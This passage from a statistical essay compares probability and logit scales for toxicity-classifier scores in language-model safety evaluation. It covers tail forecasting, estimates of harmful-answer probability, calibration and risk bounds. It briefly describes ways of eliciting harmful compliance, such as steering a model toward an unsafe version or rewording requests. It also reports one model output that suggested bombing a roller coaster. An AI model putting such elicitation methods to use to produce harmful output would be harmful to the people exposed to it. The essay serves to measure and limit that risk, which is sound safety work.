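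The average log error for the worst prompt in this test was only 0.17, a factor of 1.5, partly because the probabilities were larger. With 100 answers, the smallest positive frequency is 0.01, which leaves little room for errors of several orders of magnitude. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

### When the line misses

All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source. Even then, an evaluation set can miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 uses an especially effective attack, an evaluation set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 10,000 will contain about ten. When the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest values carry no information about the prompts that use this attack.

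Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found large underestimates on real user prompts. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, a very small set, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size that was worst for each model, the median underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 for Gemma 3 1B to 246 for Gemma 3 27B. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

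The rank-based shares in step 3 also explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. On a log scale, these shares make the highest values look slightly more common, on average, than they are. The fitted line is therefore too steep, and forecasts from ten points tend to be too high even if the true tail is perfectly straight.

Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were too high when they applied the double-log transform to Detoxify scores from WildChat. With 5,000 evaluation and 50,000 deployment scores, the average overestimate was two to three times what they would expect from a straight tail. This is consistent with Zhou's finding that Mistral-Nemo's Detoxify logits thin out faster than an exponential, since the double-log transform and the logit almost coincide for high scores. The evidence is tentative, because the excess nearly disappeared with 25,000 evaluation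 scores. A forecast of the highest Detoxify score is also only a forecast of the classifier's confidence, so it doesn't predict how often a model will cause harm.

### Estimating one prompt's probability directly

The fixed sentences are a convenient substitute for what developers care about, which is the chance of any harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate that chance for one prompt at a time, without a logit or double-log transform. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the difference:

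estimate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × P(answer | original model) / P(answer | unsafe version)]

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right result on average. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and ratings of 0.75 or more count as harmful, so converting the ratings and the threshold to logits would not change which answers count as harmful.

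To check the estimates, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers from each of five models to each of 313 harmful requests and counted the harmful answers. Most estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed well with these counts. They plot the average log ratio between estimate and count, and summarise the result as a 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples rather than as a single error figure.

The check can't verify estimates of very small probabilities. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 10^(−5) has a 90% chance of producing no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out prompts that produced none. One of the reported estimates is 5 × 10^(−12), far too small for this check to confirm. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000, a frequency of 0.001, are compatible with true probabilities from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

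Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 1.3 × 10^(−7) to 0.28, an increase of about 15 logits. An estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to other wordings.

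They also predicted the worst case among unseen prompts. If F(t) is the share of evaluated prompts with an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)^n. This formula gives the same answer on every scale, but it gives zero chance of exceeding the highest value in the evaluation set. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because there were only 2.3 times as many deployment prompts as evaluation prompts, and the random split could put rewrites of the same request on both sides. Extrapolating much further requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line that Jones and colleagues use.

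### Logit Path Extrapolation

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri introduced Logit Path Extrapolation, which also uses a less safe version of the model. The logits in its name are language model logits, not the logits of classifier scores. At every token, the method mixes the values from the two models:

mixed = α × original + (1 − α) × unsafe

At α = 1 this is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the unsafe one. The researchers sample answers at several values of α and measure the compliance rate, the share of answers that comply with a harmful request. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of this rate against α, using only rates below 50%, and extend the line to α = 1. The method therefore works with two different transformed quantities, mixing language model logits to generate text and extrapolating the logarithm of an observed frequency.

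They tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to separate requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. The method matched the AUC of ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, but that baseline sampled directly from the unsafe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to bring the two models closer together.

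The AUC would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The experiment therefore shows that the method can pick out the riskier prompts, but it gives no average error for the probabilities. The straight line is also an empirical pattern from a single model, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings.

### Scoring errors in tiny probabilities

Measuring such errors requires a choice of scale too. If the true probability is 10^(−6) and the estimate is 0, the squared error is only 10^(−12), although the estimate has missed the risk completely. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, therefore use the Itakura–Saito loss, where p is the true probability and q the estimate:

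loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

| Estimate | Absolute log error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 2 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 1 | 1.4 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times too low | 1 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 2 | 94.4 |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite |

Both measures depend only on the ratio p/q, so a tenfold error counts the same at 10^(−9) as at 10^(−5). But the Itakura–Saito loss penalises underestimates much more than overestimates. It is also a proper scoring rule, so forecasters who are unsure of the true value minimise their expected loss by reporting their average estimate. The average log errors that Jones and colleagues report weight overestimates and underestimates equally, so they don't reflect the extra danger of the log-normal baseline's frequent underestimates.

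Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models would rank a chosen token first on random inputs. They obtained the true values, between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), from about four billion samples per model and type of input, but limited each method to 65,536 model runs. Importance sampling did best. One baseline fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the language model's logit for the chosen token and its highest logit. This baseline did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, which again suggests that a curve fitted to typical cases predicts the tail poorly, even on a logit scale.

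Several methods often returned exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true values. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those values in deployment. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalize underestimates.

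The choice of penalty can reverse the ranking of methods. With roughly symmetric penalties, Parulekar and Liu's new estimator beat the strongest earlier one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily than overestimates, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

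## Which scale answers which question

An evaluator who wants to know how many outputs are harmful needs calibrated probabilities. Logits are usually better for studying extreme scores or small shifts that affect every output. Neither scale measures how severe the harm is, because a classifier's score indicates confidence that a text belongs to a class.

### Calibrated scores add up to a harm rate

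If a classifier is calibrated, averaging its scores over all outputs gives

mean score = average of P(harmful | score) = P(harmful)

so 10,000 outputs with a mean score of 0.004 should include about 40 harmful ones. The mean logit doesn't determine this number, because two models with the same mean logit can have very different mean probabilities.

Raw scores are rarely calibrated, but a labelled sample can correct them. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) simulated 20,000 texts, 20% of them positive. The raw scores averaged 39.7%. They then fitted a calibration curve to the labels of up to 200 texts from each tenth of the score range, which brought the mean score to 20.4%. A weaker classifier gave a calibrated mean of 19.7%, with a confidence interval nearly three times as wide.

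A curve fitted to one set of texts may fail on another. Wu and Resnick also simulated a second dataset in which 60% of the texts were positive, and applied the old curve without any new labels. The estimate was 52.6% with the strong classifier and only 23.9% with the weak one. Bayes' rule explains the error:

logit P(harmful | score) = log(density of the score among harmful texts / density among harmless texts) + logit(share of harmful texts)

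If harmful texts become more common but otherwise stay the same, only the last term changes, so every calibrated logit moves by the same amount. An increase from 20% to 60% adds 1.79 to each logit, but the old curve leaves this shift out. The omission matters less with a strong classifier, because the first term is large for most texts.

Another method searches for the share of harmful texts that best reproduces the new scores. It gave 60.2% and 60.5% here, but it assumes harmful texts still receive the same distribution of scores. In a simulation where the calibration curve stayed fixed instead, the method estimated 98.0% with a weak classifier when the true share was 33.4%. Someone comparing two language models rarely knows which assumption holds, so labeling some outputs from each is safer.

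The same applies to comparisons between groups of texts. Wu and Resnick found that a YouTube comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues report in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective wrongly scores German text as more toxic. A separate calibration curve for each group can correct such differences.

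Logits can help with fitting the calibration curve. Wu and Resnick used the raw score as the input to a logistic regression, so the calibrated logit is a + b × score. Scores of 0.001 and 0.01 then get almost the same probability. With a = −6 and b = 8, for example, the probabilities are 0.0025 and 0.0027. If the input is the logit of the score, they can stay far apart. Subtracting 1 from each logit, for example, gives probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.0037. Most language model outputs have scores in this range, so the choice of input can change the estimated harm rate considerably, and the evaluator can tell which curve fits better only with labels. With either input, the evaluator has to convert the calibrated logits back to probabilities before averaging them.

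### Guarantees need a limit on the score

Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an evaluator can put an upper bound on the true mean without knowing the shape of the distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the following holds with confidence 1 − δ for n independent scores:

true mean ≤ sample mean + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

With 3,500 outputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.021, seven times a typical mean toxicity of 0.003. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million outputs. Tighter inequalities exist, but they also rely on the limits.

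Logits have no such bound without further assumptions. Suppose one output in a million had a logit of ten million. It would add 10 to the mean logit, but a sample of 3,500 outputs would almost certainly miss it. The same output could add at most one millionth to the mean probability.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to logits with known limits, but the margin must be multiplied by the width of their range. ResponseGuard's logits lie between −10 and 10, so the margin for 3,500 outputs would be 0.41 logits, about four times the difference that Zhou was willing to ignore. Clipping also creates limits, but the guarantee then covers only the mean of the clipped logits.

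In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) looked for a system prompt for the language model Flan-T5-XXL under which at least 92.5% of answers would score below 0.05 on the toxicity classifier Detoxify, with 95% confidence. They tested 20 candidate prompts on 3,500 user queries. On held-out queries, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness failed this requirement, while the most helpful of the prompts that had passed the check met it. The requirement concerns a quantile, so it carries over exactly to log-odds, where the score limit of 0.05 becomes −2.94.

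A guarantee for TVaR, the average of the worst outputs, does need an upper limit on the scores. Zollo and colleagues use the approach from *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), which puts an upper bound on every quantile and averages these bounds. With 3,500 outputs, the highest observed score can bound the quantiles only up to about the 99.91% level. For the remaining 0.09% of outputs, the evaluator has to assume the worst possible score. On the probability scale that score is 1, which adds less than 0.01 to the bound on the average of the worst tenth. The logit scale has no upper limit, so the bound is infinite.

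A valid bound can still be loose, and the probability scale can hide this. Zollo and colleagues also used scored answers to ordinary queries to bound the median toxicity of answers to deliberately harmful ones. Their upper bound was 0.0154 and the actual median was 0.0008. The gap is only 0.015 in probability but 2.9 logits, or a factor of nearly 19 in odds.

Some methods don't average classifier scores at all. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the classifier only as a filter:

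1. Generate several answers to each prompt and collect human ratings for them.
2. Discard the answers that score above a cutoff, and record the worst human rating among the rest.
3. Choose the highest cutoff that keeps the TVaR of these ratings below a target, with a margin for sampling error.

Converting the classifier's scores and the cutoff to logits changes nothing here. Converting the human ratings as well would violate the theory's assumption that they are bounded, although Chen and colleagues note that more involved proofs could relax this assumption. They also give a rating of 0 whenever the system declines to answer. The logit of 0 is −∞, so a single refusal would make the mean logit of the ratings −∞.

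*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the cutoff over time and also counts a refusal as 0. Its toxicity experiment uses Detoxify scores in place of human ratings, so it tests the statistical method but not how well the scores agree with human ratings.

Whether scores are bounded also matters for ranking models. The theorems behind the dominance tests of Nitsure and colleagues assume that scores lie between two finite values, which is true of their −log p scores only if every p stays above some fixed positive number.

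### Where logits have the advantage

Mean logits are more efficient than mean probabilities for detecting a change that shifts every logit by a similar amount, such as a new system prompt that makes a model slightly ruder throughout. Suppose the logits are normally distributed with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, and the change raises each of them by 0.1. An evaluator who compares mean logits needs about 6,300 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. Comparing mean probabilities takes about 19,000, because a few high scores account for most of the variance. If the change affects only a few outputs, mean logits can be no more efficient than mean probabilities, or even less efficient.

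Logits also suit the study of extreme scores, and Zhou recommends them for estimating tail indices from classifiers of this kind. The finer resolution of logits is useful only if differences between extreme scores reflect real differences between outputs.

### Confidence and severity

Perspective's guidance treats a score as the share of readers who would call a text toxic, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the text is 90% as bad as possible. The training labels are also shares. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a software documentation page that reproduces the guidance, 3 to 10 people label each comment, and if six out of ten call it toxic, its label is 0.6.

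On this reading, the logit is the logarithm of the ratio of readers who object to readers who don't. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 logits and means that the share of readers who don't object falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000. Ten ratings of a single comment are too few to detect this difference, but ten ratings for each of 100 comments should include about ten from readers who don't object at a score of 0.99 and about one at 0.999. Evaluators can therefore test extreme logits on groups of texts, but the test would still measure agreement rather than severity. Nearly everyone may recognise a crude insult as toxic, while readers may disagree about a serious threat in coded language.

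The guidance suggests thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 for research on harassment. For filtering toxic text out of datasets, it suggests 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. In logits, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 are 0.85, 2.2 and 2.9.

Hartmann and colleagues dispute this interpretation, arguing that the scores do not match prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. They also report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation does not mention. A long answer that turns abusive after that point could therefore get a low score. Vidgen and colleagues describe raw scores as ordinal, meaning that only their order is informative. A score twice as high does not imply that a text is twice as likely to be abusive, or that the abuse is twice as severe.

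Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and higher quotas in February and will not help users migrate. Evaluators who have kept their texts and labels can switch to another classifier by fitting new calibration curves to its scores, as Wu and Resnick did when Perspective itself changed. In May 2022, they noticed that it had begun to return much lower scores for many comments. They fitted new curves using the same 3,460 labelled comments as before, and their calibrated estimates changed little, while the raw averages dropped sharply.

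Some services score the severity of a harm separately from its probability. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes both scores for each type of harm in a Gemini model's response, and warns that one can be high while the other is low. In its sample output, the probability score is higher for sexual content than for hate speech (0.23 against 0.11), but the severity score is higher for hate speech (0.28 against 0.09). The logit can't turn a confidence score into a measure of severity, because it is an increasing transform and would keep the harms in the same order as their probabilities.

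Google illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences in its Gemini API documentation. "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a reader might consider the second more severe.

### Do gaps in logits match human judgement?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether equal gaps in a toxicity classifier's logits correspond to equal gaps in human-judged severity. Indirect evidence casts doubt on this correspondence at both ends of the scale.

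For harmless texts, gaps between logits may not correspond to anything people notice. Vidgen and colleagues found that annotators labelled nearly all tweets with low Perspective scores as non-toxic. Such yes-or-no labels could hardly distinguish a score of 0.001 from one of 0.01, although the two are 2.3 logits apart. These gaps still strongly affect the mean logit.

Even the order of the scores can be wrong for harmful texts. In the experiment by Zollo and colleagues, the most helpful system prompt led the model to suggest sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. Detoxify gave higher toxicity scores to about 7.5% of the other answers under that prompt, and probably not all of them were worse. The suggestion contains no insults or swear words, which Detoxify responds to strongly. A toxicity classifier can therefore underrate dangerous advice, though one answer isn't enough to tell how often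 this happens.

A direct test could show people pairs of outputs and ask which is worse. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, assigns each text a severity s such that

log-odds that people judge text i worse than text j = sᵢ − sⱼ

If the classifier's logits measured severity, the log-odds that people judge one text more severe than another would rise linearly with the gap between the texts' logits. The researcher should check this separately for pairs of harmless outputs and pairs of clearly toxic ones. If people split evenly regardless of the gap, the logit scale's extra resolution does not measure severity in that range.

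### When compression helps

Developers who train a language model with a reward model may want to compress extreme scores. Some training methods sample several answers to a prompt and reinforce those with above-average rewards. In this invented example, the reward model gives the fourth answer 20 by mistake:

| Answer | Raw reward | Difference from average | Sigmoid of reward | Difference from average |
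|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5.75 | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 1 | −4.75 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | −3.75 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 20 | +14.25 | 1.00 | +0.22 |

With raw rewards, the mistake raises the average so much that training discourages the third answer, even though it is the best of the other three. The sigmoid limits the mistake's effect on the average, so training encourages the third answer. Training still encourages the fourth answer most, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the rewards.

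Bounding the reward also removes the danger in the proof by Kwa and colleagues that motivated Zhou's experiment, because training can't raise a bounded reward indefinitely. The danger may be small in practice, since according to Zhou, Kwa and colleagues measured two reward models and concluded that current ones have light tails.

Compression leaves little incentive to improve answers that already have high rewards, because rewards of 10 and 12 both become almost exactly 1. A developer can reduce this problem by subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt before applying the sigmoid. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference. Whether training on this probability leads to a better model depends on how accurate the reward model is.

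### Choosing a scale

The table assumes that the evaluator has saved the classifier's raw values, or scores precise enough to recover them.

| Question | Scale | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of outputs is harmful? | Calibrated probability | The mean estimates the share directly | Label outputs from each model across the whole range of scores |
| What share scores above a threshold? | Either | The share is the same if the threshold is converted too | Try nearby thresholds and count tied scores |
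| Which model's worst tenth is more harmful? | Calibrated probability | The average estimates the harm rate among the highest-scoring outputs, and it can be bounded | Repeat with logits and with narrower tails, and report any reversal |
| How quickly do extreme scores thin out? | Logit | The ceiling at 1 does not distort the fit | Compare several thresholds, report the scale parameter as well as ξ, and test the fit |
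| How many more harmful outputs does one group get? | Calibrated probability | Differences correspond to numbers of outputs | Calibrate each group separately |
| Did a change shift all outputs by a similar amount? | Logit | Typical outputs provide most of the evidence | Compare several quantiles, including high ones |
| How severe are the worst outputs? | Neither | Scores measure confidence | Have people rate the highest-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest |
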